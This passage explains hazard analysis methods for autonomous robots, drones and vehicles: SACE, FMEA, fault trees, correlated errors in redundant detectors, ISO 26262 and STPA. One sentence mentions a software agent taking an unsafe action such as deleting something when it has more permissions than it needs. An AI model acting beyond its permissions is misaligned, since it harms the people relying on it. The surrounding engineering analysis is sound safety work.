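In Stage 2 of SACE, engineers look for dangerous decisions, starting with the domain model and the operating scenarios from Stage 1. Hawkins and colleagues have them set a start and an end for each scenario and list the steps in between. Some steps are understanding points, such as detecting a bed, which the engineers write as yes-or-no questions like "Is there an obstacle in the path?" Others are decision points, where the system has to choose what to do, such as whether to slow down for the bed. The engineers then mark every step at which the system may interact with something in the domain model.

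For the hospital robot, the decision points might be:

- when to leave the pharmacy
- whether to go through the fire door
- how fast to take the corner
- how to respond to something in its path
- where to wait at the ward

At each decision point, the engineers list the system's options. *Analysing the Safety of Decision-Making in Autonomous Systems* (Osborne, Hawkins and McDermid, 2022) limits these to what the system can control, which for a mobile robot means speed and direction. The engineers then combine each option with each possible real state of the world and each possible belief, meaning what the system's internal model currently represents. Suppose a porter may be pushing a bed out of a side room into the robot's path. Two real states, two beliefs and four options give 16 cases. The potentially dangerous ones are in bold.

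| Real corridor | Robot's model | Keep speed | Slow down but keep going | Steer round | Stop and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bed | Bed | **Collision** | **Collision at lower speed** | Safe if there is room | **May block the bed** |
| Bed | Clear | **Collision** | **Collision at lower speed** | Safe by luck | **May block the bed** |
| Clear | Bed | Safe by luck | Safe but slow | **May steer into a passer-by** | **Person behind may run into it** |
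| Clear | Clear | Safe | Safe but slow | **May steer into a passer-by** | **May block the corridor** |

In the first row, the robot has detected the bed, and the danger comes entirely from its choice. Hawkins and colleagues describe the same problem in an insulin pump that correctly registers a rise in a patient's blood sugar but keeps the infusion rate unchanged. Engineers therefore have to analyse the option of doing nothing too. The third row covers phantom obstacles, such as those that low sun on a polished floor might produce. Engineers could easily leave this case out because there is no real object in the way.

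The engineers also assess how bad each outcome could be and what would make it worse. In one SACE example, a robot that hits an adult may cause a bruise, but the same collision could break a small child's bones.

### Why the belief is left out of the hazardous scenario

Once they have marked the dangerous cases, the engineers write each one in a standard form: the operating scenario, the relevant state of the environment, and the decision. For the hospital robot, one hazardous scenario would be:

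*The robot is following its route to the ward; a bed is crossing the route; the robot keeps its speed and direction.*

This wording covers the first two collisions in the "Keep speed" column, whether or not the robot had detected the bed. Hawkins and colleagues leave the belief out because they regard it as only a hypothetical cause of the failure. If the engineers instead wrote "the robot fails to detect a bed and hits it" in the hazard log, someone might improve the detector and close the entry, even though faulty decision software could still drive the robot into a bed it had detected. Without the belief, the entry stays open until the engineers have dealt with every cause they can find.

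Leaving out the robot's belief also shortens the list, since the ten dangerous cases in the table become five hazardous scenarios. The engineers still keep the belief in the record of the analysis because it helps them choose a remedy. They need to improve the robot's sensing if it didn't detect the bed, or change how it decides if it did. They can investigate the belief further with a perception HAZOP.

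The engineers then validate the list by checking that it covers all the relevant people, objects and decision points, and that each scenario is clear enough for someone to write a safety requirement from it. An independent expert can review the list and the reasoning behind it, or the engineers can simulate the scenarios to look for outcomes they missed. They use the results as evidence for the safety case's claim that they have identified the hazardous scenarios.

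### Functional hazard assessment in aviation

In a functional hazard assessment, experts list each function an aircraft has to perform, the phases of flight in which it matters, the ways it could fail, the effects and the possible remedies. For a drone that carries blood samples between hospitals, one function might be keeping clear of other aircraft. If the drone loses this function while cruising, it could collide with one, and a remedy might be a second, independent sensor. Engineers do this assessment early in the design, first for the whole aircraft and then for its systems, and update it as the design changes.

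*Towards Computational Functional Hazard Assessment (CFHA)*, a NASA Ames Research Center paper by Mbaye, Hulse and colleagues, explains that engineers use a functional hazard assessment to set safety requirements, choose the hazards for later analysis and decide how rigorously to test each function. If the assessment is wrong, they may test the aircraft thoroughly against the wrong requirements.

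Mbaye and colleagues argue that the assessment of an autonomous aircraft must cover its operation and environment more fully than usual. In an ordinary aircraft, the pilot is expected to deal with a storm, and failing to do so would count as human error. If the aircraft flies itself, engineers must design it to cope with the storm. They must therefore consider disturbances that occur when nothing has failed, as well as interactions with people, other systems and the weather.

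The environment also changes how serious a failure is. If an uncrewed aircraft crashes in open country, it may hurt nobody, but the same failure over a city could kill people. The aircraft's job matters too, and it can change between flights. A firefighting drone might watch a fire on one flight and deliver supplies on the next. A single severity rating for "loss of thrust" would hide these differences.

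Covering them makes the assessment much larger, and engineers may not know the details of the operation early in the design. Mbaye and colleagues propose that experts use simulations and records of past incidents to find more hazards, then repeat the analysis as they learn more. They acknowledge that simulations take a lot of work and still reflect the analyst's assumptions. Incident records may also be incomplete, especially if people submit them voluntarily. The argument for widening the assessment is convincing, but the computational method is still a proposal, with no trial showing that it finds hazards experts miss.

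### Too many combinations

Suppose a system has 10 decision points, each with four options, and six features of the environment that are either present or absent. The number of cases is

10 × 2⁶ × 4 = 2,560

If the system can also be right or wrong about each of the six features, the number of cases grows by another factor of 2⁶, to 163,840. At one minute per case, the first list would take about 43 hours and the second about 2,700 hours. Real features often have more than two values, and the calculation leaves out timing, so a thorough team could face many more cases.

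The simplest way to shorten the list is to ignore features that don't matter at a given decision point. For example, Osborne and colleagues consider a shuttle bus about to enter a roundabout. They include a cyclist coming from the right but leave out a pedestrian on the footpath 20 metres behind, who won't influence the decision. Leaving out the pedestrian is reasonable, but influence on the decision is too narrow a test. A car close behind the shuttle might not influence the decision, yet it determines whether a sudden stop causes a crash. It is safer to include any feature that could change the decision or its outcome.

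Teams can also remove combinations that seem impossible. In their robot example, Hawkins and colleagues rule out the case in which the robot changes path to avoid an object it hasn't detected. Osborne and colleagues keep a similar case in their table and label it safe but based on a mistaken understanding. Keeping it seems wiser, because a robot may change path for another reason and miss the object by chance. A team that deletes the case may overlook a detection fault that would cause a collision on another trip.

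Molloy and McDermid suggest skipping a guide word when it gives the same result as an earlier one. For instance, "less" may add nothing after "no". This saves time, but two deviations with the same result can have different causes and need different remedies.

Osborne and colleagues go further by analysing the decisions first, then applying HAZOP only to the steps that could contribute to a dangerous outcome. They tested this on delivery robots in a university building and derived 32 safety requirements, 29 for the robots and three for the building's control system. A full HAZOP ran to 834 lines and produced no further requirements for the robots. This is encouraging, but it comes from one robot system in a building where the engineers could control the doors, lighting and lift. The researchers also did both analyses themselves, so they may have overlooked the same things each time. If the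 domain model leaves out something important, such as a glass partition, both analyses can miss it.

A team can instead sample the combinations systematically. With six yes-or-no features, six well-chosen settings can cover every combination of values for every pair of features. This reduces the 2,560 cases to 10 × 6 × 4, or 240. However, the sample may miss a given combination of three features. The hospital robot might cope with any two of a wet floor, low sun and a crouching child but hit the child when all three occur together. The team should add such combinations by hand when there is a physical reason to expect trouble, and use simulation to search for others.

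The team should record the cases it dropped and the assumptions behind each choice, whichever shortcuts it uses. For example, the hospital's analysis may have assumed that only one robot would use the corridor at a time. If the hospital later buys a second robot, the engineers will need to find every case they dropped because of that assumption.

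## How are failures listed and rated when a component is trained?

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a design, write down each way a part can fail, and work out how each failure would affect the whole system. A perception HAZOP starts from wrong outputs instead of parts, and SACE's decision analysis starts from the choices a system faces. The US military issued a procedure for FMEA in 1949, and carmakers adopted the method in the 1970s.

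One row of an FMEA for the hospital robot might cover the brake. The brake's function is to stop the wheels on command, and one failure mode is that it doesn't engage, perhaps because of a broken wire. The robot would then roll on and might hit someone, unless a self-test at the start of the trip had revealed the fault. The team rates the row and names someone to deal with it. They normally assume that nothing else has failed at the same time, which keeps the table manageable but leaves out dangerous combinations of failures.

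### When a part is wrong but not broken

Engineers can fill in the brake's row from physics and repair records, but a person detector doesn't wear out. It may miss a crouching child on its first day of use, without triggering a fault light, while running exactly the software that passed its tests. A spare robot with the same model would probably miss the child too, because the cause lies in how developers made the model.

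The frequency of failure also depends on whom the robot meets. Suppose the detector misses 1 in 1,000 standing adults and 1 in 10 crouching children, and 1 in 100 people in the corridor is a crouching child. The overall miss rate is 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.1, or about 2 in 1,000, and about half of the people it misses are children. A single row for "misses a person" would hide this, so the team needs a row for each group that the detector handles differently.

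A detector's main failure modes resemble the deviations in a perception HAZOP, but an FMEA also traces each one to a cause that someone can fix. The causes below are examples, and most failure modes could have several.

| Failure mode | Possible effect in the corridor | Example of a cause | Where the cause arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed object | The robot hits a person in a wheelchair | The training images included few wheelchairs | Data |
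| False object | The robot brakes and a porter runs into it | Annotators marked reflections as people | Labels |
| Wrong class | The robot treats a child as a trolley and expects her to stay still | Annotators had no rule for partly hidden people | Labels |
| Wrong position | The robot stops too close to someone | Someone knocked the camera out of line | Deployment |
| Late detection | The robot starts braking too late | The robot's processor is slower than the test computer | Deployment |
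| Overconfidence | The robot doesn't slow down when it should be unsure | Developers rewarded correct answers but didn't check the confidence scores | Training |

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) includes a similar table for AI systems in general, including software agents. For example, an agent might take an unsafe action because its instructions are ambiguous or it has more permissions than it needs. An attempt to delete something is a warning sign, and a separate gate that checks each action can block it. The table suggests causes, warning signs and controls but has no ratings, so a team would still have to decide what to fix first.

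### The risk priority number

Teams often rate each row's severity, occurrence and detection from 1 to 10, then rank the rows by the product of the three ratings, called the risk priority number. A high detection rating means the existing checks would probably not catch the problem in time.

Suppose the team rates "misses a crouching child" at 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 5 for detection, and "brakes for a reflection" at 5, 6 and 3. Multiplying the ratings gives both failures a score of 90, although missing the child could lead to a much worse injury. If a slightly better check then reduces the first failure's detection rating to 4, its score falls to 72 and it ranks below the second. The ratings are only ranks, so an 8 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a 4, but multiplying them assumes it is.

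The number is even less reliable for trained components, because the team may have little evidence for the occurrence rating. If the true occurrence rating in the child's case is 4 instead of 2, the score doubles to 180. It is safer to look at severity first and use the other ratings to decide what to do about it. The American and German car industries moved in this direction in 2019, when their joint FMEA handbook replaced the number with an action priority that engineers look up in a table.

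### A worked fault tree

A fault tree can show the combinations of failures that an FMEA leaves out. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in 1962 for the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An analyst starts with one unwanted event and works down to its causes. An OR gate means any one of the causes below it is enough to produce the event above it, and an AND gate means all of them must occur.

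Suppose the hospital robot has a camera channel and a lidar channel, each with its own trained model, and stops if either detects a person. The probabilities below are invented and apply to each encounter with someone in the robot's path.

- **The robot doesn't stop for the person (OR)**
  - Neither channel detects the person (AND)
    - The camera channel misses: 1 in 1,000
    - The lidar channel misses: 1 in 1,000
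  - The decision software keeps going despite a detection: 2 in a million
  - The brakes fail: 1 in a million

If the two channels fail independently, they both miss 1 person in a million (0.001 × 0.001). Adding the other branches raises the total to 4 in a million. With ten encounters on each of 40 daily trips, the robot would fail to stop about once every 20 months.

Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's misses have a cause that defeats both channels. If p is each channel's miss rate and β is the shared fraction, then

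P(both miss) = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With β = 0.1, this is 0.0001 + 0.00000081, or about 1 in 10,000, which is a hundred times worse than the independent case. The robot fails to stop about 15 times a year. In the tree, the shared cause becomes a single event that can make both channels fail. Improving the brakes or adding a third channel with the same weakness would make almost no difference.

The AND gate is correct only because the robot stops when either channel detects someone. If the designers required both channels to detect someone, perhaps to avoid needless stops, a miss by either would keep the robot from stopping. The gate would then be an OR, and the robot would miss about 2 people in 1,000.

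### Why trained channels fail together

A gap in the training examples can affect every model trained on them. If nobody in a wheelchair appears in the recordings, both of the robot's channels may handle wheelchairs badly. If annotators mark people in the camera images and copy the marks to the lidar data, both models learn the same error from one mistake.

Buying the channels from different suppliers may not help. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) point out in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that suppliers may use the same public data sets or adapt the same foundation model (a large general model that developers train further for particular tasks). They also found that models of similar design tended to make similar errors.

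Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of neural networks to measure how sharing training data affects the correlation between their errors. When the networks were trained to recognise handwritten letters, the correlation was 0.71 if both learned from the same images and 0.58 if they learned from separate sets. For small photographs of animals and vehicles, it was about 0.74 and 0.65, respectively. Changing a network's design or its starting values made almost no difference.

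Separate data therefore reduced the correlation, but most of it remained, perhaps because some images are hard for any network. For rare failures, the correlation ρ plays nearly the same role as β, since the joint failure rate is about ρp + p². At a correlation of 0.58, two channels that each miss 1 person in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 1,700. This is a rough guide to a real robot, because the networks in the experiment had far higher error rates on much simpler tasks.

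A rule such as "slow down when unsure" may also miss the errors that both networks share. Gottschalk and colleagues found that the networks' errors coincided almost perfectly on the images where both were most confident, even with separate training data.

In *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, Nagao and Machida (2026) ran object detectors on 2,000 images per camera from a driving simulator and counted both missed and false objects as errors. A single detector was wrong on an average of 19.4 percent of objects. Two different detectors were both wrong on 9.6 percent, and five were all wrong on 4.4 percent. If five detectors each had a 19.4 percent error rate and failed independently, they would all be wrong on only about 0.03 percent.

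The choice of detectors also affected how often errors were shared. Two detectors from the YOLO family shared errors on 15.6 percent of objects, compared with 7.1 percent for the best pair of different designs. One detector with five cameras mounted side by side reduced shared errors to 9.7 percent, about the same as two different detectors with one camera. These figures come from a single simulated town, so they are better evidence that errors overlap than of how much they would overlap on a real road.

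Software agents have the same problem when one language model checks another's work. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent for random guesses. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies, so a more accurate checker may not be more independent of the model it checks.

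Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving two channels are nearly independent takes roughly as many labelled test images as testing the complete system directly, which removes much of the reason for splitting the system into channels. Most teams will still have to assume a value for β. They should record that value in the safety case and check whether the system would still be safe if β were several times higher. A bumper that cuts the power on contact is a useful addition because it has no trained model, although it acts only once the robot has touched someone.

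### A proposal to adapt the worksheets

Chambers proposes adapting HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees and layer of protection analysis so that engineers in British industry can use them for AI. The example is a small driverless vehicle that carries materials around a factory. Chambers presented the work at a conference in 2025. The Health and Safety Executive funded it, but the proposal is not the regulator's policy.

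For HAZOP, Chambers adds guide words such as "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Under "misinterpretation", for example, the vehicle might mistake a reflective floor for open space. "Insufficient or biased training data" appears in two places in the fault tree, so engineers should not treat the branches as independent.

The risk priority numbers in the FMEA worksheet can be misleading. An attack that feeds false data to the sensors has the maximum severity of 10 but scores 160, the lowest of the four rows, while a route-planning failure with a severity of 7 scores 168. The worksheet also mixes failure modes with causes. For example, it lists contaminated training data as a failure mode, but contaminated data could cause several of the failures that a detector might show.

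In a layer of protection analysis, engineers take the yearly frequency of an initial problem and multiply it by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed. Chambers assumes that changing conditions cause a dangerous navigation error once every ten years. The safeguards are an internal anomaly detector, a remote operator, a separate lidar system and an emergency stop button:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 collisions a year

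This is ten times better than the target of 0.00001. However, Chambers warns that the anomaly detector could fail together with the main AI if developers trained them on similar data. If the two always failed together, the result would only just meet the target. The remote override and the stop button could also fail together, because both need a person to act. If the same distracted operator was responsible for both, the frequency would rise to 0.0001, ten times worse than the target.

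Chambers concludes that engineers can't assume the layers are independent. This conclusion is more convincing than the multiplication in the worksheet. Chambers calls the worksheets an initial step. They could help engineers and AI specialists discuss the same system, but they are conceptual examples and don't test whether the adapted methods find more hazards.

### Severity, exposure and controllability in cars

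Carmakers use a different rating for hazards caused by malfunctions. Their standard is ISO 26262, which complements ISO 21448 and its triggering conditions. In a hazard analysis and risk assessment, engineers combine each malfunction with a driving situation and rate the result on three scales:

- **Severity**, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for injuries that are likely to kill.
- **Exposure**, from E0 to E4, for how often the vehicle is in that situation. Unlike the occurrence rating in an FMEA, it doesn't measure how often the part fails.
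- **Controllability**, from C0 if people can generally avoid the harm to C3 if they can hardly do so.

The ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), which sets how rigorously engineers must develop and test the functions that prevent the hazard. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that the highest total, S3 + E4 + C3 = 10, gives ASIL D, the strictest level. If no rating is zero, totals of 9, 8 and 7 give ASIL C, B and A, and lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

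Suppose a car can brake hard by itself on a motorway, and engineers rate this S3 and E4. If most drivers could override the brakes in time, they might choose C2, for a total of 9 and ASIL C. The same 2018 paper predicts that the controllability rating will generally rise to C3 once the car no longer relies on a driver's constant supervision, since the person inside may be blind or unable to drive. This hazard would then be rated ASIL D.

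Rating everything C3 is cautious, but it has drawbacks. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) notes that parts from older vehicles will inherit stricter requirements than their designers had in mind, so engineers have to analyse them again. The controllability rating also becomes less informative, because a car that can reach the hard shoulder after a fault gets the same rating as one that can only stop in a live lane.

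Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026), in *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, propose two ratings to fill this gap. Transferability, from T0 to T3, describes how reliably the vehicle can hand control to a backup system and reach a minimal risk condition, the safest state available when it can't continue. Predictability, from P0 to P3, describes how well other road users can anticipate what the vehicle will do. In both cases, 0 is best. They combine the ratings as

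C = min(3, T + penalty)

where the penalty is 0 for P0 or P1, 1 for P2 and 2 for P3. A lorry with a dependable backup (T1) whose braking often surprises other drivers (P2) would therefore get C2.

Engineers would support the transferability rating by deliberately causing faults and recording whether the vehicle reaches a safe place in time. They would do this separately for each set of operating conditions, because a lorry designed to pull onto the shoulder can't do so where roadworks block it. They would then have to lower the rating for that stretch of road or keep the lorry off it.

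The proposal is useful because it replaces the driver's reactions with things engineers can test. But adding ranks has much the same weakness as multiplying them. Shinde and colleagues present the formula only as an illustration, and warn against counting the backup twice, once to lower the rating and again as the measure that meets the resulting requirement. Their ratings would supplement the official controllability rating in ISO 26262, which does not include them.

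### Requirements for data and training

An integrity level sets how careful developers must be, but doesn't specify which images to collect. AMLAS, York's companion to SACE for trained components, covers the choice of data more directly. Developers turn the system's safety requirements into ones they can test on the model, such as a maximum miss rate at a given distance. They then justify the data as relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. For the hospital robot, images of streets would have little relevance, and a set without wet floors would be incomplete. Developers also explain their choice of model and training method, keep the final test data away from the people who train the model, and check the finished model inside the robot.

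ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, likewise treats the data set as something engineers must specify, design, check and maintain. The team can use both documents to turn the causes listed in its FMEA into requirements and tests. If the detector misses wheelchairs, for example, the remedy might be to require a minimum number of wheelchair images and then test the detector separately on wheelchair users.

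Barker, Groom and Hussain (2025), in *A Functional Safety Approach to Support Maritime Autonomy*, caution that AMLAS is still developing and isn't yet suited to the highest integrity levels. They use IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in safety systems, for a ship's collision-avoidance system. Their example requirements cover the amount of data, object types, the weather and where the images come from. Developers also write labelling guidelines, set a minimum number of annotators and have independent people check random samples.

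These measures suit a model that doesn't change after training. IEC TR 5469 has a separate class for AI that no known method can make acceptably safe. Barker and colleagues give the example of a controller that keeps learning in an open environment, and they advise against relying on such a controller alone for a safety function. Engineers should instead restrict its learning in service, have a more predictable system check its decisions, or provide a safe way to shut it down.

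## How are hazards found when no component has failed?

Engineers use FMEA and fault trees to trace harm back to a part that went wrong, such as a broken wire or a detector that missed someone. But accidents can also happen when every part works as specified. NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost this way in 1999. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. The sensors also normally gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, but the software requirements didn't mention this. The programmers had made the software start early to spread out the processor's work, so it registered the false signal as a landing and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

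Leveson and Thomas (2018) describe this accident in their handbook on System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding such hazards in advance. They treat safety as a problem of control. Engineers list the commands that people and machines give, work out when each command would be dangerous, and look for reasons it might be given then. The reason could be a broken part, but it could also be a badly chosen rule or outdated information.

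In a 2025 MIT thesis, Wataru Suzuki applied STPA to the semi-automatic driving planned for Japan's Tokaido Shinkansen. He found that even if no component had failed, a train could depart with a passenger undetected between its doors and the platform doors. Driverless cars can also create hazards when they interact with other road users. Waymo, for example, issued a recall because its robotaxis had passed stopped school buses.

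### Losses and hazards

Suppose the hospital keeps the fire door in the robot's corridor open, and the fire alarm panel closes it when an alarm sounds. The panel also stops the robot so that it won't get in anyone's way. Both rules are sensible, but if the alarm sounds while the robot is in the doorway, the robot stops there and the door can't close.

Engineers begin an STPA by listing the losses, meaning the outcomes that the people affected find unacceptable. They then list the hazards that could lead to each loss in the worst circumstances:

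- **H-1:** The robot is too close to a person to stop in time. This could lead to injury or death.
- **H-2:** The fire doorway stays open during a fire. This could also lead to injury or death.
- **H-3:** Urgent medicine doesn't reach the ward in time. This could harm a patient.

Leveson and Thomas want each hazard to describe the whole system. "Brake failure" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one possible cause of H-1, and starting with it could distract the team from other causes. A fire doesn't belong there either, because the engineers can control whether the doorway is clear but not whether a fire starts.

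The team also has to decide what counts as the system. If the robot's supplier analyses only the robot, H-2 may never appear on the list. The system in this example therefore includes the robot, the fire door, the alarm panel and the staff.

The engineers then reverse each hazard to get a constraint. For H-2, the constraint is that the fire doorway must close during a fire. They can add a second constraint in case the first fails, requiring that someone find out the doorway is still open and clear it. Neither constraint specifies a solution, so the designers can compare several.

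### The control structure

In the second step, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands and what information comes back. They put controllers with more authority higher up, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up. The same information fits in a table:

| Controller | Command | Recipient | Feedback to the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ward staff | Go, pause | Robot's software | Robot's position on a screen |
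| Alarm panel | Close | Fire door | Whether the door has closed |
| Alarm panel | Stop | Robot's software | None |
| Robot's software | Drive, steer, stop | Wheels and brakes | Wheel speed, camera and lidar data |

Each controller has a control algorithm for choosing commands and a process model that represents the current situation. For a nurse, the control algorithm would be the ward's procedures, and the process model would be what she believes the robot is doing.

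Drawing the structure can reveal problems before further analysis. In this case, the alarm panel commands the robot to stop without receiving information about the robot's location. The panel's commands to stop the robot and close the door can also conflict, because the stopped robot may block the door.

### Four ways a command can be unsafe

An unsafe control action is a command that leads to a hazard in some context because a controller gives it, withholds it, mistimes it or holds it for the wrong duration. The engineers check every command in the structure for all four possibilities. For the robot's stop command, they might find these:

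| How the command is unsafe | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The software doesn't command a stop when a person is in the robot's path | H-1 |
| Given | The software commands a stop in the fire doorway while the alarm is sounding | H-2 |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software commands a stop too late to avoid a person coming round the corner | H-1 |
| Ended too soon or held too long | The software keeps the robot stopped after the path has cleared, while a patient needs the medicine | H-3 |

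The context matters because stopping is safe in most of the corridor but dangerous in the doorway. Engineers describe the real situation, not the controller's model of it, as they do for hazardous scenarios in SACE. An entry stays on the list even if a safeguard already exists. For example, a porter might push the robot out of the doorway, but there may be no porter nearby.

Leveson and Thomas call the four categories provably complete, meaning that every unsafe command fits one of them. The team can still miss some of the contexts in which a command is unsafe. For example, the doorway entry appears only if someone considers what happens during a fire alarm.

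### Loss scenarios and constraints

The engineers next write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur or how a correct command could fail to have its intended effect. For the blocked doorway, they might write:

1. **A flawed rule.** The robot's software stops the robot wherever it is when the alarm sounds, because its programmers were thinking of an open corridor.
2. **A wrong process model.** The programmers change the rule so that the robot leaves the doorway before stopping. But builders have moved the door since the supplier mapped the corridor, so the robot stops in the new doorway.
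3. **A correct command with no effect.** The software commands the wheels to drive out of the doorway, but a bed blocks the way.

Leveson and Thomas give a subtler example of a wrong process model in an aircraft's automatic brakes. When the brakes pulse to prevent a skid, the measured wheel speed may briefly fall to zero. If the brake controller treats this correct reading as a sign that the aircraft has stopped, it will withhold braking while the aircraft is still moving along the runway.

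The engineers reverse each unsafe control action to get a constraint on the controller. For example, the robot's software must not hold the robot in a fire doorway while the alarm is sounding. They derive more specific requirements from the loss scenarios. The robot may enter a doorway only if there is room for it on the other side, the hospital must update the map before the robot uses a moved door, and the alarm panel must alert staff if a door hasn't closed. The engineers link each requirement to its scenario, unsafe control action, hazard and loss, so that anyone who later wants to remove the requirement can see why it is there.

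Leveson and Thomas warn against reducing a scenario to a single cause, such as "sensor failure". A list of single causes is little more than a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), and it can leave out combinations such as a moved door and an outdated map.

### Deciding what to analyse first

STPA has no built-in rating of risk. Suppose the robot spends two seconds in the fire doorway on each of its 40 daily trips, or 80 seconds a day. If alarms occur at random times, the robot would be in the doorway for about one in 1,080 of them. A team might reasonably give this hazard a lower priority than a collision, but the estimate is too low if the robot ever waits in the doorway for someone to pass.

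The lists can become long. In *Safety Analysis of eVTOL Operations based on STPA*, Elizebeth, Chen and colleagues (2025) analysed electric air taxi flights between London Heliport and Silverstone Aerodrome and found 317 unsafe control actions. They looked for causes of only the 110 they ranked highest, leaving about 65 percent without causal analysis. Those 110 still led to 432 requirements, from which they selected 124 distinct ones as high priority. Of these, 56 addressed gaps in existing aviation regulations, policies or procedures.

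The ranking is therefore very important. It combined the severity of the loss, the controller's position in the structure and experts' scores for factors including likelihood and detectability. Likelihood and detectability resemble the occurrence and detection ratings in an FMEA, and they reintroduce some of the same uncertainty. Leveson and Thomas note that people are poor at judging the likelihood of unusual events, and they have seen real projects dismiss hazards as marginal despite plausible causes. A team that has to rank its list should at least keep the lower entries in the hazard log.

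An FMEA is still needed alongside STPA. Elizebeth and colleagues cite a comparison in which FMEA found more hazards from component failures, while STPA found more from software errors.

### Why a learned policy resists the second step

In reinforcement learning, developers train a system by trial and error, rewarding good results and penalising bad ones. The result is a policy, which converts observations into actions. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

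π* = arg max E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r is the reward at each step, E is the average over many runs, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37 percent as much as an immediate one. Unless the developers add separate constraints, safety affects what the system learns only through the rewards and penalties. A drone could therefore learn to fly too close to trees if the reward for arriving sooner outweighs the penalty for a near miss.

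Engineers analysing an ordinary drone can divide its controller into parts that detect obstacles, plan a path and control the motors, then examine the commands and feedback that pass between these parts. A policy trained end to end may have no such parts, because a single neural network converts sensor readings into motor commands and the logic for avoiding a tree is spread across its parameters.

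The control structure is still useful, because engineers can draw the policy as a single box with its commands, sensors and human supervisors around it. They already treat pilots this way, since nobody can draw a pilot's decision-making as a circuit. Finding causes is harder. Engineers can ask a pilot what she believed and check the procedures she was following, but a network has no written control algorithm to read and often no process model that they can inspect directly.

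### RL-STPA

*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the mission instead of the controller. Engineers list the losses and hazards as usual, then split the mission into phases, such as take-off and landing. They can base the split on time, expert knowledge or similar patterns of activity in the network. Developers still train one policy on the whole mission, because training on each phase separately could remove useful behaviour that spans several phases. Engineers then test the policy on each phase for unsafe control actions.

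To find loss scenarios, analysts disturb the system, for example by adding noise to the sensors, blocking up to half the field of view, delaying the motors' response or increasing the wind. They compare the resulting paths to see which conditions go with which failures. They can then restrict the system's use or change its training, and they repeat the analysis after any retraining.

Senczyszyn and colleagues tried the method on a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. The drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles, fly no faster than 15 metres per second and deliver each package within 0.5 metres of its target. They divided the mission into take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing, but reported results only for obstacle avoidance. In each run, the drone started at a fixed distance from a tree and had to reach a point on the other side.

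They ran 20 trials in each condition. The last column below, added here, gives the highest failure rate consistent with each result at 95 percent confidence.

| Wind | Successful runs | Success rate | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| 2.25 m/s | 20 | 100% | 14% |
| 4.5 m/s | 19 | 95% | 22% |
| 9 m/s | 11 | 55% | 65% |
| 18 m/s | 8 | 40% | 78% |

The disturbances revealed a weakness. A developer who tested the drone only in still air would have seen 20 successes and might have stopped there. Senczyszyn and colleagues attributed the failures mainly to avoidance manoeuvres that were too weak or too strong, which describes what the drone did but doesn't fully explain why. They acknowledge that they can find statistical links between conditions and failures but have only a limited understanding of the causes inside the network. Some failures in the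 strongest wind may also reflect the drone's physical limits, since the wind speed of 18 metres per second was higher than the drone's permitted flying speed.

### Is 4.5 metres per second a safe limit?

Senczyszyn and colleagues' results don't support their conclusion that the drone was safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its original training, with obstacles that don't vary in size and wind of up to 4.5 metres per second.

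One problem is the number of runs. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 20 successes in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. Setting this to 5 percent gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so even a perfect score could conceal a failure rate of about 14 percent. At 4.5 metres per second, the drone failed once, and the true rate could be as high as 22 percent. The observed rate of 5 percent would already be too high for most uses. If each delivery involved passing ten trees, and the outcomes were independent, the drone would complete only 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent, of its deliveries.

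More runs would narrow the range. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 percent, the researchers would need 299 runs without a failure. For a rate below 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000. That many runs may be practical in simulation, but they wouldn't show how closely the simulation matches a real forest.

A more basic problem is that the researchers counted a run as a success if the drone reached the other side, even when it flew closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle, which they had defined as a hazard. The drone did this even with one tree and no wind. The 100 percent score therefore measures how often the drone completed the task, regardless of whether it met the safety constraint. The researchers should have reported how often it came too close, and by how much.

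With three trees close together and no wind, the success rate fell to 90 percent, and the drone again broke the separation limit several times. The condition that obstacles must not vary in size would exclude some of these cases, but it would be hard to meet in a forest.

Testing each phase separately can also miss hazards that depend on how the drone enters a phase. On a real delivery, a drone may reach a tree while turning, climbing or recovering from a gust, but these tests began from a standard position. Engineers should therefore add tests that run from one phase into the next.

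Senczyszyn and colleagues planned to retrain the drone for 3 million steps at each wind level and to penalise it for flying too close to obstacles, but they didn't report the results. The experiment therefore shows that disturbing a trained policy can reveal failures, but it doesn't yet show that using those failures in training makes the policy safer.

### A robot that supports patients during mammography

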